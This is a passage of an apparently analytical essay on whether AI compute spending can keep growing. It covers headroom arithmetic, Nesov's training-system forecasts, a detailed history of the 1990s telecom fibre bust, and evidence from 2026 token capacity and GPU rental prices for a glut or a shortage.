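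You's example starts with two companies that hold 20% of the world's compute between them. Their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, so their share grows by a third each year (4 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.33). After two and a half years it has doubled to about 40%. After five it is above 80%:

**20% × 1.33⁵ ≈ 84%**

The world's stock of computing power has grown more slowly than that since You's analysis. If it keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, as it did in the year to mid-2026, the two companies' share would grow by 54% a year and pass 80% in early 2029. If all five developers in the table quadrupled their compute every year, their combined share would reach 80% before the end of 2027.

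The leading AI developers' computing power would probably start growing more slowly before they were using all the available chips. Other companies hold much of the remaining capacity under long contracts, and the last chips would be the most expensive to obtain because their users value them most. Meta, for example, is unlikely to give up the chips that run its advertising business. Demand from the leading developers might lead chipmakers to produce more, which would postpone the limit, but there is little sign of that yet.

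Once the headroom is gone, You calculated, fourfold annual growth in computing power would require capital expenditure on AI to more than double every year, even with better chips. If price-performance improves at its long-run rate of 30% a year, spending would have to roughly triple each year (4 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 3.1). From the $1 trillion that You considered plausible for 2027, doubling every year gives $8 trillion in 2030, around 7% of today's world output, while tripling gives $27 trillion, about a quarter of it. Such growth would be feasible, You concluded, only if AI had begun to accelerate the whole economy dramatically.

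OpenAI's budget already implies slower growth. The company told investors in February 2026 that it would spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030, and a July presentation raised this to about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. The later figure also covers infrastructure, so part of the increase may be a change of definition. If OpenAI spends $50 billion of the $856 billion in 2026 and its spending then rises at a steady rate, that rate is about 65% a year. With improvements in chips, its compute would grow between 2.1-fold and 2.5-fold a year, close to what You's argument predicts for a developer that has used up its headroom. OpenAI could raise the budget again, as it did in July.

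The power forecasts imply a smaller slowdown. OpenAI expected its data centres to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If they reached 12 gigawatts at the end of that year, their capacity would have grown 2.5-fold a year from the end of 2025, down from 3-fold a year over the previous two years.

The headroom argument is the hardest of the three to refute because it rests on arithmetic. The date when the headroom runs out is much less certain, since it depends on how fast chip production grows and how much compute other users will give up. In You's view, progress would not stop at that point. Even with flat spending, the stock of chips would keep growing for years, and developers could keep training new models with the compute they had.

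### Nesov's forecast for training systems

Vladimir Nesov, who writes detailed forecasts of AI training hardware, reached a similar conclusion in 2025 by asking what the largest single training system would cost. His speeds are for 16-bit arithmetic, about half the 8-bit figures:

| Year | Training system | Speed, FLOP per second | Cost | Possible training run, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 Nvidia A100s | 7 × 10¹⁸ | | 2 × 10²⁵ |
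| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 10²⁰ | $4 billion to $5 billion | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 2026 | 400,000 to 500,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22 billion to $28 billion | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| 2028 | later chips | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion | 5 × 10²⁸ |

The 2022 system trained GPT-4, and the 2026 system is the data centre that the developer Crusoe is building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas. Speed rises about 160-fold from the first to the second, or 3.55-fold a year.

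Better chips account for a small part of this growth. Nesov put the cost of a system, including servers, networks and buildings, at about $45,000 per H100 and about $55,000 per Blackwell chip, which is two and a half times as fast. The cost of a given amount of computing therefore halved in two years, so a dollar bought about 1.4 times as much each year. The rest of the growth came from spending, which rose about 2.35-fold a year between the systems of 2024 and 2026. At that rate, the 2028 system would cost about $140 billion, which Nesov considered barely plausible, and the 2030 system about $770 billion, which he thought nobody would pay unless AI had become far more valuable by then.

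If spending stops rising, growth in computing power comes only from better chips and falls from 3.55-fold a year to 1.4-fold. Nesov describes this as 3.7 times slower, meaning any given increase takes 3.7 times as long. A tenfold increase would take nearly seven years instead of less than two. The computing power of training systems would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

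Completely flat spending is a harsh assumption, and Nesov has since allowed for growth of about 10% a year, which brings the second 2,000-fold increase forward to about 2045. Competition might also cut Nvidia's large margin on its chips, but that can happen only once and would save roughly three years at most. On the other hand, chip companies pay for research out of their sales, so if spending stops growing, chips may improve by less than 1.4-fold a year.

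Nesov has since lowered his estimates for actual models. His June 2026 update, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, gives about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest model of 2026, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, and 2 × 10²⁸ for the largest of 2028. Each is less than half of what the hardware in the 2025 forecast would have allowed. If the Mythos 5 figure, which is an inference, is right, the largest training run grew about 2.6-fold in the year or so after Grok 4, well below trend. But the projected 15-fold increase by 2028 would bring growth back to almost 4-fold a year, so the update doesn't imply an earlier slowdown.

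The model of 2028 would also have less than a quarter of the training data it could make good use of. It would offset some of this shortage by learning more from the same amount of computation, because it would use only about a thirtieth of its parameters for each token, compared with an eighth in 2026. Nesov guesses that the gain from 2026 to 2028 would be equivalent to perhaps 20 times as much compute.

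The estimate that growth will slow between 2027 and 2029 depends mostly on revenue. Nesov reasoned from the example of the largest technology companies that a product mildly useful to everyone in the world earns about $100 billion a year, which is too little to pay for a trillion-dollar training system. Rapid growth could continue for one more step if a single AI company earned about $1 trillion a year.

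Revenue has risen faster than most people expected. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* shows OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual rate rising from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. Anthropic's revenue ran at about $46 billion a year in the second quarter, so it would have to grow more than twentyfold to meet Nesov's condition. If it tripled every year, it would do so in early 2029, just in time to pay for the next step. OpenAI expects less revenue than that, and the July presentation put its 2030 figure at $350 billion.

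## The case that AI investment will end as the telecom boom did

If revenue does not grow fast enough to pay for the next round of data centres, investment in AI could fall sharply instead of levelling off. People who expect this often compare AI with the internet boom of the late 1990s, which ended in two collapses. Shares in dot-coms, companies that did business on the web, began to fall in March 2000. Over the next two years, most of the companies that built long-distance networks to carry internet traffic went bankrupt.

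The telecom collapse is the closer parallel, because the network builders had borrowed heavily to install expensive physical capacity before customers needed it. In *Technology manias*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko (2008) estimated that real capital investment came to about $150 billion in the US telecom bubble and only $10 billion to $20 billion in the dot-com bubble. In his view, Yahoo alone had more than paid for all the failed dot-coms. PBS reported in 2001 that an estimated 250,000 telecom workers had lost their jobs that year, three times the losses at dot-coms.

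The dot-com collapse helped cause the telecom collapse. Dot-coms had been expected to use much of the new network capacity, but many could no longer raise money to pay for it. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in July 2002, John Legere, chief executive of the network builder Global Crossing, described losing such customers (*Financial Turmoil in the Telecommunications Marketplace*, 2006).

### The building race

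The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local and long-distance telephone service in the United States to more competition, just as the public was starting to use the web. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000, and argues that neither can be understood without these changes in technology and regulation. *Cutting the cord* (Carbone, 2006) found that US telecom employment grew 36% between January 1996 and March 2001.

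More than a dozen companies built long-distance networks of optical fibre, thin strands of glass that carry data as pulses of light. They buried the fibre between cities or laid it on the seabed, often along the same routes. Gerena cites a telecom consultant who recalled that in Washington, D.C., each company dug a trench beside the one a rival had dug the month before. The mayor eventually imposed a moratorium on trenching.

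### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

The builders and their investors were counting on extraordinary demand. The best-known evidence for it was an estimate that network traffic was doubling every 100 days. It came from UUNET, a subsidiary of the telecom company WorldCom that ran one of the largest internet backbones (the high-capacity links between cities). Dreazen, in *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, traced the estimate's first formal appearance to a 1997 paper by the software company Inktomi that quoted UUNET's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell.

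In April 1998 the US Commerce Department repeated the claim in a report on the digital economy, crediting UUNET and citing the Inktomi paper. Coluccio's *off-topic* (2010), a message to a mailing list of network engineers, reproduces the passage. Elsewhere in the report, the department cited a telephone interview with someone at the market research firm J.D. Power for the same claim, as TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003) points out. Officials then used the figure in many speeches. Readers could easily have taken it for a government statistic, though nobody in government had measured it.

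According to Odlyzko (2010), in *off-topic*, O'Dell and John Sidgmore, another WorldCom executive, used the figure for the capacity of UUNET's own network during most of the period from 1997 to 2001. Sidgmore told a conference in 1998 that UUNET's competitors were not growing as fast and were losing customers to it. When an engineer in the audience asked him about traffic, he answered about capacity, and neither seems to have noticed. Journalists and investors took the figure to mean traffic on the whole internet.

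UUNET did little to correct them. In September 2000 its chief operating officer told the Washington Post that internet usage had doubled every three months for five years. Even capacity could not have grown that fast for that long. In early 2001 UUNET advertised that it had enough high-speed line to circle the Earth ten times, or about 250,000 miles. Odlyzko calculated in *Internet growth myths* that if this network had grown eightfold a year since the end of 1994, it would have started with an eighth of a mile of line.

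Odlyzko and his colleague Kerry Coffman, both then at AT&T's research laboratories, estimated the traffic itself. They found that it had grown about 100-fold during 1995 and 1996, as the public began using the web, so the claim had once been roughly right. From 1997 traffic about doubled each year. If it had instead doubled every 100 days, it would have grown 12.6-fold a year (2 multiplied by itself 3.65 times). This table starts both growth rates from Odlyzko's estimate for the end of 1997:

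| December | Estimated US backbone traffic, terabytes a month | Traffic if it had doubled every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 2,500 to 4,000 | 2,500 to 4,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000 to 8,000 | 31,000 to 50,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000 to 16,000 | 390,000 to 630,000 |
| 2000 | 20,000 to 35,000 | 4.9 million to 7.9 million |

Over three years, doubling every year gives 8-fold growth, while doubling every 100 days gives about 2,000-fold growth. A company that built for the faster rate when demand grew at the slower one would have about 250 times the capacity it needed.

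Odlyzko's estimates are rough. Most internet companies kept their traffic secret after 1994, and by "doubling" he meant anything from 70% to 150% growth a year. But the estimates would have to be enormously wrong for traffic to have doubled every three months, as was claimed. Odlyzko calculated in *Internet growth* that if traffic had grown that fast since 1994, each of 500 million internet users would have been moving about 1.5 million bits per second around the clock by the end of 2000. Most of them had modems that could carry at most 28,000 bits per second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

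Many engineers knew this at the time. Odlyzko later asked people who had run networks what they had believed, and Lee (2010), in *off-topic*, quotes his summary of their answers. Newcomers and people at small, fast-growing firms tended to take the claim seriously. Veterans at large networks could see from the traffic they exchanged with UUNET that it was false. They rarely said so in public, some because they did not want to criticise a colleague in front of outsiders, and others because they found the claim useful when asking their own managers for money.

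At the end of 2000, Odlyzko met the managers of AT&T's internet business, who had been telling customers that total internet traffic was growing tenfold a year. He persuaded them that it was only doubling. AT&T's own traffic was growing fourfold, so the company was rapidly gaining market share. Many of the managers seemed disappointed, partly because the story that AT&T was falling behind had helped them get resources.

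### Why growing traffic did not save the builders

The network companies failed even though their market was doubling every year, partly because capacity grew much faster. According to Odlyzko's figures, published in The Economist and quoted by TaoSecurity, the amount of fibre in the ground increased fivefold in the four years from the start of 1998. Over the same period, better equipment at the ends of each strand let it carry 100 times as much data.

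**5 times the fibre × 100 times the capacity per strand = 500 times the capacity**

Demand for transmission only quadrupled. Four years of doubling would have produced more growth than that, but the total probably included telephone calls, which were growing about 10% a year. The 500-fold figure is the increase in what the fibre could have carried with the latest equipment on every strand. Nobody had installed that much equipment, but the possibility weakened prices because owners of existing fibre could add capacity without digging another trench.

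The builders had also hoped that cheap capacity would create its own demand, which proved optimistic on a Swiss academic network that Odlyzko studied. In December 1998 the network tripled the capacity of its badly congested link to the United States. Traffic rose briefly and then returned to its usual growth rate, about 88% a year over almost five years. Most homes and many businesses still had slow local connections, so they could not have used much more long-distance capacity even at a very low price.

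Prices fell by an average of 65% in each of the two years before Dreazen's article, which appeared in the Wall Street Journal in 2002. A simple calculation shows what this does to an industry whose traffic doubles:

**change in revenue = growth in traffic × change in price = 2 × 0.35 = 0.7**

Revenue from carrying the traffic falls by 30% a year, so after two years it has halved, even though customers are sending four times as much data. Real companies also sold other services, and long contracts protected some of their income, but they had borrowed on the assumption that revenue would rise. Legere told the Senate Commerce Committee that, according to the Wall Street Journal, the industry had borrowed over $1.5 trillion in bank loans and more than $600 billion in bonds between 1996 and early 2001.

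### Loans from equipment makers

Some of the borrowed money came from the equipment manufacturers, which lent customers the money to buy their products. This is called vendor financing. The manufacturer can record a sale at once, but it has received only a promise of payment. If the customer fails, the manufacturer loses the loan and any future orders, and it has to compete with its own second-hand equipment when creditors sell it.

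Lucent, then the world's largest maker of telecom equipment, relied heavily on financing its customers. Its financing commitments more than doubled during its 1999 financial year and reached $7.2 billion by March 2000, about 19% of a year's sales, according to Lehman Brothers figures in CFO. InternetNews' *Lucent Still Sees Light At End Of Tunnel* puts the total at $8.1 billion and reports that customer bankruptcies left Lucent with billions in unpaid bills. Its Canadian rival Nortel had $4.1 billion in such commitments at the end of 2000, according to eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires*. Nortel had extended $150 million in credit to one small carrier, NETtel, which filed for bankruptcy in October 2000. The highest bid for all of NETtel's assets was $21.4 million.

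Winstar, a wireless carrier that depended on Lucent for both equipment and credit, missed about $75 million in interest payments in April 2001. It then filed for bankruptcy and sued Lucent for $10 billion, alleging that Lucent had broken their supply agreement (Gregson, 2001, *Winstar bankruptcy, lawsuit detail ugly side of vendor financing*).

The equipment makers shrank along with their customers. Lucent lost $8.8 billion in one quarter of 2001, when its sales fell 28%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lucent Reports $8.8-Billion Loss*. Most of the loss came from laying off workers and writing off equipment. Nortel lost $19.4 billion in one quarter of the same year. Lazonick and March report in *The Rise and Demise of Lucent Technologies* that Lucent's revenue fell from $38.3 billion in 1999 to $8.8 billion in 2006, when the French company Alcatel took it over. Its workforce fell from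 153,000 to 29,800 over the same period.

### Global Crossing

Global Crossing forecast demand correctly and still failed. Its founders started it in 1997 to lay the first transatlantic cable not built by a group of established telephone companies. They planned to sell capacity to new carriers that would otherwise have had to pay those companies' high prices. While advising on lawsuits after the crash, Odlyzko learned that the business plan had correctly assumed traffic would double each year (*The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, 2023).

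Global Crossing wrongly expected its competitors to have trouble getting undersea fibre, cable-laying ships and permits. They got all three, and several built their own cables, many of them encouraged by the belief that traffic was growing tenfold a year. Global Crossing made its position worse by expanding into networks on land, where it faced still more rivals. It eventually had 101,000 miles of routes in 27 countries.

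Legere told the senators that the company had planned to have some spare capacity. A cable takes years to finance and lay, so a company that expects traffic to double each year has to build for several times current demand. Analysts had forecast that customers would use up the spare capacity across the Atlantic by 2003 and across the Pacific by 2004. In mid-2001, however, customers realised that capacity was plentiful and stopped buying, hoping for lower prices later. Sales fell short just when the company needed cash to pay interest on more than $8 billion of debt.

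Global Crossing and other carriers could hide some of this weakness by trading capacity with each other. The House Financial Services Committee explained that a carrier could count the capacity it sold as revenue and the capacity it bought in return as a capital expense. Reported revenue rose even if little money changed hands. In September and October 2002, the House Energy and Commerce Committee held hearings on whether these trades were shams (*Capacity Swaps by Global Crossing and Qwest*, 2002). Legere denied that the accounting had caused Global Crossing's troubles. Odlyzko, who has no stake in the matter, also thinks the dubious accounting came later, once competition had arrived.

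Legere cut the workforce from nearly 14,000 to 5,000, but the company still filed for bankruptcy on 28 January 2002 (CNN/Money, *Global files for bankruptcy*, 2002). At its peak it had been worth almost $50 billion. Two Asian companies offered $750 million for a majority stake, on condition that creditors wrote off much of its $12.4 billion in debt (Information Age, 2002).

Researchers still disagree about how much blame the false traffic figures deserve. Sidak argued that WorldCom misled its competitors into building too much, and that they had reasonable grounds to believe a company that dominated the backbone business and answered to regulators. This account only partly fits Global Crossing, which did not use WorldCom's growth rate but suffered because so many others did. In *question about Internet traffic growth rates during the bubble years*, the summary of a longer paper, Odlyzko (2010)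 is less forgiving of the industry's leaders. He wrote that leaders who had seen growth rates of both twofold and tenfold could no longer "distinguish 2 from 10".

WorldCom went bankrupt in July 2002, weeks after admitting that it had overstated its profits by $3.8 billion. The fraud made the crash worse but did not start it. Michael Powell, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), pointed out that WorldCom's shares had already fallen from more than $60 to about $1 by the day before the news came out.

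### The size of the bust

Noam (2006) found that capital investment by telecom companies fell by half and that the industry did not stabilise until 2004. US business investment in information technology as a whole fell less, by almost 17% in 2001, and was growing again the next year.

Starr (2002) reports in *The Great Telecom Implosion* that half a million telecom workers lost their jobs in two years. The Senate committee's chairman gave similar figures at the July hearing, with 317,777 jobs lost in 2001 and 165,840 in the first half of 2002. Starr also reports that an index of communications technology shares fell 86% and an index of wireless company shares fell 89%.

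Starr's often-repeated count of 23 bankruptcies is probably too low for the whole bust. Powell gave the senators the same number, but he counted only fixed-line and fixed-wireless carriers that had failed since November 2001, which excludes Winstar, NETtel and others that failed earlier.

Estimates of the money lost vary from $100 billion to $4 trillion, mainly because they measure different things. The largest is Noam's figure for the worldwide fall in share values, much of which was paper wealth that had existed for only a year or two. Powell put the fall in the United States at about $2 trillion. Newswise reported an estimate that investors might never recover $700 billion of the $900 billion they had put into the sector. The smallest is Odlyzko's estimate of physical waste. He thought that about $100 billion spent on long-distance fibre in the United States had been almost useless.

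Estimates of the industry's debt vary just as widely. The Los Angeles Times (2002) gives a peak of $306 billion in 2000, while Powell cited estimates of nearly $1 trillion and Noam gives more than $1 trillion worldwide. Lenders did not lose the full amount, because they recovered part of what they were owed or took over the companies.

Writers on the bust also often say that only 2.7% of the fibre was in use. The figure comes from Dreazen's article, which attributes it to the research firm TeleGeography and applies it to all the fibre installed in the United States. It is weak evidence of the extent of overbuilding, because even a well-planned network would have had a good deal of unused fibre. Digging the trench is most of the cost of a fibre route, so a sensible company puts in many more strands than it needs at first. Odlyzko notes that carriers commonly buried four conduits, the pipes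 that hold the cable, and pulled fibre through only one. The fall in prices is better evidence of a glut, because carriers with scarce capacity would not have cut prices by 65% a year.

### What survived

The networks kept running through the bankruptcies. Powell told the senators that the 23 bankruptcies had caused customers only the most minor disruptions, and Legere said that Global Crossing's bankruptcy had not affected a single customer. Companies that shed their old debts in bankruptcy could charge less than competitors that had avoided it, which kept prices low and put those competitors under more pressure.

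Stronger companies then bought the networks, often cheaply. Shares in Level 3, another fibre builder, had fallen from $130 to $4 in little more than a year. The company survived, and a $500 million investment from a group led by Warren Buffett allowed it to start buying weaker rivals. WorldCom's network eventually went to the telephone company Verizon. Another large backbone went from the carrier MCI to Cable & Wireless and, after that company's American business went bankrupt, to the hosting company Savvis. An engineer who worked for Savvis in 2010 said in the thread Lee started that Savvis's core network still descended from MCI's.

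The fibre may have been less useful than people often assume. Odlyzko had no firm data, but his impression from talking to people in the industry was that carriers never used much of what they had laid around 2000, because better fibre soon came on the market. In at least some cases, they ran the new fibre through conduits that had been left empty. If he is right, the trenches and conduits were the most lasting part of the investment.

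### The argument applied to AI

The argument that AI will follow the same path is compatible with AI being useful. Internet traffic kept growing during the bust, and the web became as important as its supporters had said it would. The companies that built the networks lost money because they owed fixed payments to lenders and suppliers while competition and better equipment cut the price of what they sold.

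AI companies have taken on similar commitments, and Anthropic's purchase contracts alone run to hundreds of billions of dollars. Several developers and cloud companies are also building for the same customers. As with Global Crossing, this can leave capacity idle even if nobody is wrong about demand. If three companies forecast the market perfectly and each builds enough to serve half of it, a third of their combined capacity will stand idle.

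Sellers of AI computing can lose revenue even as use grows, if prices fall fast enough. If use grows 2.6-fold a year, as the world's stock of chips recently has, their total revenue falls when the price of a unit of computing drops by more than about 62% a year (1 − 1 ÷ 2.6). A company with a fixed number of chips, all in use, is in a weaker position because it cannot sell more, so any fall in price reduces its revenue, however fast the market is growing. Newer chips that do the same work for less money make such a fall more likely.

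Suppliers are also financing their customers again, as they did in the telecom boom. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz calculated in 2025 that Nvidia's investments in its customers came to $110 billion, or 67% of its revenue over the previous year. Lucent's loans to its customers had been 24% of its revenue. Nvidia relied more on a few buyers than Lucent had, with its two largest customers accounting for 39% of its sales, compared with 23% for Lucent.

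The comparison with Lucent probably overstates the danger to Nvidia. By Tunguz's figures, Nvidia's operations brought in $15.4 billion of cash in a single quarter, while Lucent's brought in about $300 million, adjusted for inflation, in all of its 2000 financial year. Nvidia could therefore absorb losses on its investments that would have ruined Lucent. But if Nvidia's customers are buying chips partly with its money, some of today's demand would disappear when that money stopped.

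The Irish Times column *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (November 2026) warns that the longer the investment surge and the financial engineering behind it go on, the more damage their end is likely to do. The telecom boom lends this some support. Each further year of building added debt and capacity that the industry later had to write off, and capacity trades between carriers helped keep investors from seeing the problem sooner. Odlyzko thinks that creative accounting delayed the financial collapse by about a year, until 2002.

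Fast revenue growth does not rule out a similar bust. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic more than tripled in the first eight months of 2026, so use is growing faster than prices are falling. Network companies could have said the same in 2000. Legere testified that the price of capacity had been dropping for years while demand grew fast enough to raise revenue, until customers noticed the glut in 2001 and stopped buying.

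## The case that AI faces a shortage of capacity, not a glut

Owners of AI chips spent most of 2026 raising their prices, whereas telecom carriers were cutting theirs for years before customers noticed the glut. People who reject the telecom comparison conclude that AI has too little capacity. They argue that customers use new chips as soon as they are installed, and that physical limits stop anyone from building far ahead of demand.

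The venture capital firm Redpoint Ventures argued in a 2026 market update that physical limits make data centres harder to build speculatively than the fibre networks of the 1990s, according to City AM's *Why the AI boom can’t be compared to the dotcom bubble*. Network builders could add fibre cheaply, but a data centre is expensive, needs a great deal of power and is hard to expand without committed customers. Redpoint found that customers had committed to more than 90% of new data-centre capacity before construction began.

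Most of the people who hold this view sell AI computing or invest in it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thinks the world has seriously underbuilt its computing infrastructure, according to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*. OpenAI needs investors to help pay for about $750 billion of compute commitments. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, describes its chips as durable, productive assets in high rental demand. Some widely quoted figures on rising rents come from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI. But Epoch AI, which doesn't sell chips, also wrote in November 2026 that demand continued to exceed supply.

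### How many tokens the world can produce

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) compares how many tokens the newest chips could produce with rough measures of how many tokens people want. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla wrote it for a series of informal, opinionated analyses that represent their authors' views, not the institute's, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

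Emberson and Sevilla imagined running a single model on all the Blackwell GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. There were 3.4 million of them, enough to fill 48,000 racks of 72, and they made up about 40% of the world's AI compute. They chose Kimi K2.6, then the most capable open model on Epoch AI's index. It has 1 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token.

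A chip serves a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole input at once and stores the intermediate results in memory. In the second, called decoding, it produces the answer one token at a time, and for every token it has to fetch the model's parameters and the stored results from memory. The speed of arithmetic limits prefill, and the speed of memory limits decoding. A rack can decode some requests while it starts on the next ones, so the two kinds of work overlap:

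**time to serve a batch = the longer of total arithmetic time and total memory time**

A GB200 rack needs about 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic for each request with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Fetching the model's parameters from memory takes about 869 milliseconds for the whole batch, whatever its size, and each request adds half a millisecond of memory time. With a batch of 10 requests, the rack would spend nearly all its time waiting for parameters and produce only about 11,000 tokens a second. With about 870 requests, arithmetic and memory each take 1.3 seconds, and output rises to about 670,000 tokens a second. Larger batches don't raise output further, because arithmetic becomes the limit.

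Real systems are slower. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs of the closely related Kimi K2.5, collected by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The chips reached about 65% of their rated speed in arithmetic and 30% in moving data. Epoch AI also allowed for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together. The final estimate for a GB200 rack was about 400,000 tokens a second. Across all the racks, the totals were:

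| Input and output per request | Output tokens a second, all racks | Average per rack |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 (general use) | 20 billion | 420,000 |
| 25,000 and 1,000 (typical coding agent) | 6 billion | 125,000 |
| 128,000 and 1,000 (long agent session) | 500 million | 10,000 |

Making the input 16 times as long cuts output 40-fold. Part of the reason is that attention, the step in which a model relates each token to all the earlier ones, requires computation that grows with the square of the input's length. Long inputs also fill the memory with stored results, so fewer requests fit in a batch.

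### Whether demand is catching up

These Blackwell chips could have served everyone in early 2026. The research group Exponential View estimated that all providers together processed 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second, which is less than the chips could produce with short or medium requests. The surplus was probably larger, because this estimate appears to include input tokens. If inputs were eight times as long as outputs, users needed only about 560 million output tokens a second, one thirty-sixth of what the chips could produce with short requests.

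Much of that surplus is theoretical. Developers use a large share of their chips for research and training, and the leading closed models may be much bigger than Kimi K2.6. OpenAI charged 7.5 times Kimi K2.6's price for output from GPT-5.5, which Epoch AI guesses was significantly larger.

The forecast of a shortage therefore rests on growth rates. Epoch AI estimated that supply was growing 3.4-fold a year and demand about 10-fold, based on token counts from Google and Exponential View. At those rates, the ratio of demand to supply rises 2.9-fold a year, and a 36-fold surplus would disappear in a little over three years.

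Demand from programming could exceed capacity much sooner. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 1 million output tokens per person per day. Apple reportedly let some engineers spend $300 a day on AI, enough for 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. About 14 million software engineers worldwide use AI every day. If they all used it as heavily as Meta's employees or those Apple engineers, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The top of that range is eight times what the Blackwell chips could produce in long agent sessions.

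Some engineers already use far more than Apple's allowance. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at list prices in October 2026, up 62% from September. The heaviest tenth used at least $23,000 worth. OpenAI's researchers don't pay those prices, so their usage is better evidence of how much agents can consume than of how much customers would buy.

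The 10-fold estimate for demand is the weakest part of the study. Google reported about 480 trillion tokens a month in May 2025 and 3.2 quadrillion a year later, a 6.7-fold increase, according to announcements collected in Heffernan's *Industrialising Intelligence*. Token counts also combine tokens from small models with those from large models, which need more computing power per token, so the counts can rise faster than the need for chips. Demand also depends on price. GPT-4o cost a sixth to a quarter as much as GPT-4 when OpenAI launched it, and some of the growth in use must have come from price cuts like that.

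Agents distort the counts further. More than 85% of their tokens come from cached prompts, according to Andreessen Horowitz, because an agent rereads nearly the same material at every step. The chips can reuse stored results for that material instead of processing it again. Epoch AI's study treated each request as new, so it probably understated how many agents the chips could serve.

The index Li used to measure agent capacity avoids this problem because it treats all but about 1,000 tokens of each request as already stored. Li found that agent capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. iXBT's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* gives a 90% range of 4.2-fold to 5.1-fold for the growth in agent capacity. Blackwell chips supplied 73% of the agent capacity but only half of the raw compute.

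So the capacity that Epoch AI had expected to run short first has grown faster than the May study assumed. If demand grew as fast as Google's token count, which rose 6.7-fold, it was outgrowing that capacity by a factor of only about 1.5 a year, instead of 2.9. But Google's count covers every kind of use, and use by agents is growing much faster than the rest. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models, agent traffic grew 37-fold between early February and November 2026, while traffic from people grew 5-fold, according to Menlo Ventures, an investor in OpenRouter.

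### Rents, quotas and contracts

Prices avoid many of the problems with token counts, because a customer who pays more for the same chip presumably needs it more. Rents rose steeply for most of 2026:

| Chip | Change in rent, January to October | Dollars an hour, 7 September | Latest reported price |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | +35% | 3.28 | 2.74 (mid-October) |
| H200 | +160% | 4.56 | 6.53 (late 2026) |
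| B200 | +120% | 6.75 | 9.52 (28 November) |

Andreessen Horowitz calculated the percentages from data collected by the compute-trading platform Ornn, and Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports them. Even the A100, a chip from 2020, cost more to rent than it had in January. Every chip model in the data rented for 9% to 143% more than it would have if it had lost value evenly over six years. The September prices are also Ornn's and appear in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), which attributes the rise in H100 rents to companies that could not get enough newer chips.

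The best evidence for a shortage is that rents for two of the main AI chips more than doubled in nine months, even though the world's stock of AI compute was growing about 2.6-fold a year. Demand must have grown faster than supply. In the telecom bust, supply grew faster than demand and prices collapsed.

The rental figures are rough, however. In mid-October, customers were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100 while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Most capacity is rented under long private contracts, which these indices don't cover.

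Sellers also raised list prices or rationed capacity. The cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% from 1 October (Scott, 2026, *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*). Anthropic lowered its customers' usage limits at peak hours and offered incentives to work at other times. Chips can be scarce at peak hours and still sit idle at night, so usage limits are weaker evidence of a shortage than rental prices.

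The market weakened in November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply". According to NOWnews, an executive at one company that serves AI models said multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30% to 40% in a few weeks. Eugene Cheah, the chief executive of Featherless AI, signed leases of three to five years at up to 20% below October's average. SemiAnalysis found a smaller fall of 10% in November in contract rents for the B300 and GB300. For many contracts, this was the first monthly fall it had seen.

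SpaceX, which rents out part of its Colossus data centres, has reportedly cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12. Sen also reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that Anthropic has declined to renew a lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX is offering those for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, below the market price but still above the price in September.

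Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that rents are falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips but rising significantly for large blocks with fast networks, which would reconcile the two sets of facts. IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* reports that he also asked to rent GB300s for his own company's models, provided they were already running. Musk gave no prices, and he rents out chips, so he gains if people believe that large clusters are scarce. But his explanation is plausible, because large models need many chips working closely together. The leading developers, who run the largest models, use less than half of the world's compute, so they could be short of capacity while owners of small clusters struggle to find customers.

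The fall also followed a steep rise. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the B200 price in late November about 40% above Ornn's figure for early September. One month of falling rents doesn't amount to a glut, but it undercuts the claim that buyers will take any chip at any price.

### What customers pay AI developers

Demand for chips ultimately depends on demand for what they produce. Developers usually report their sales as a run rate, which takes the revenue of a recent period and extends it to a full year:

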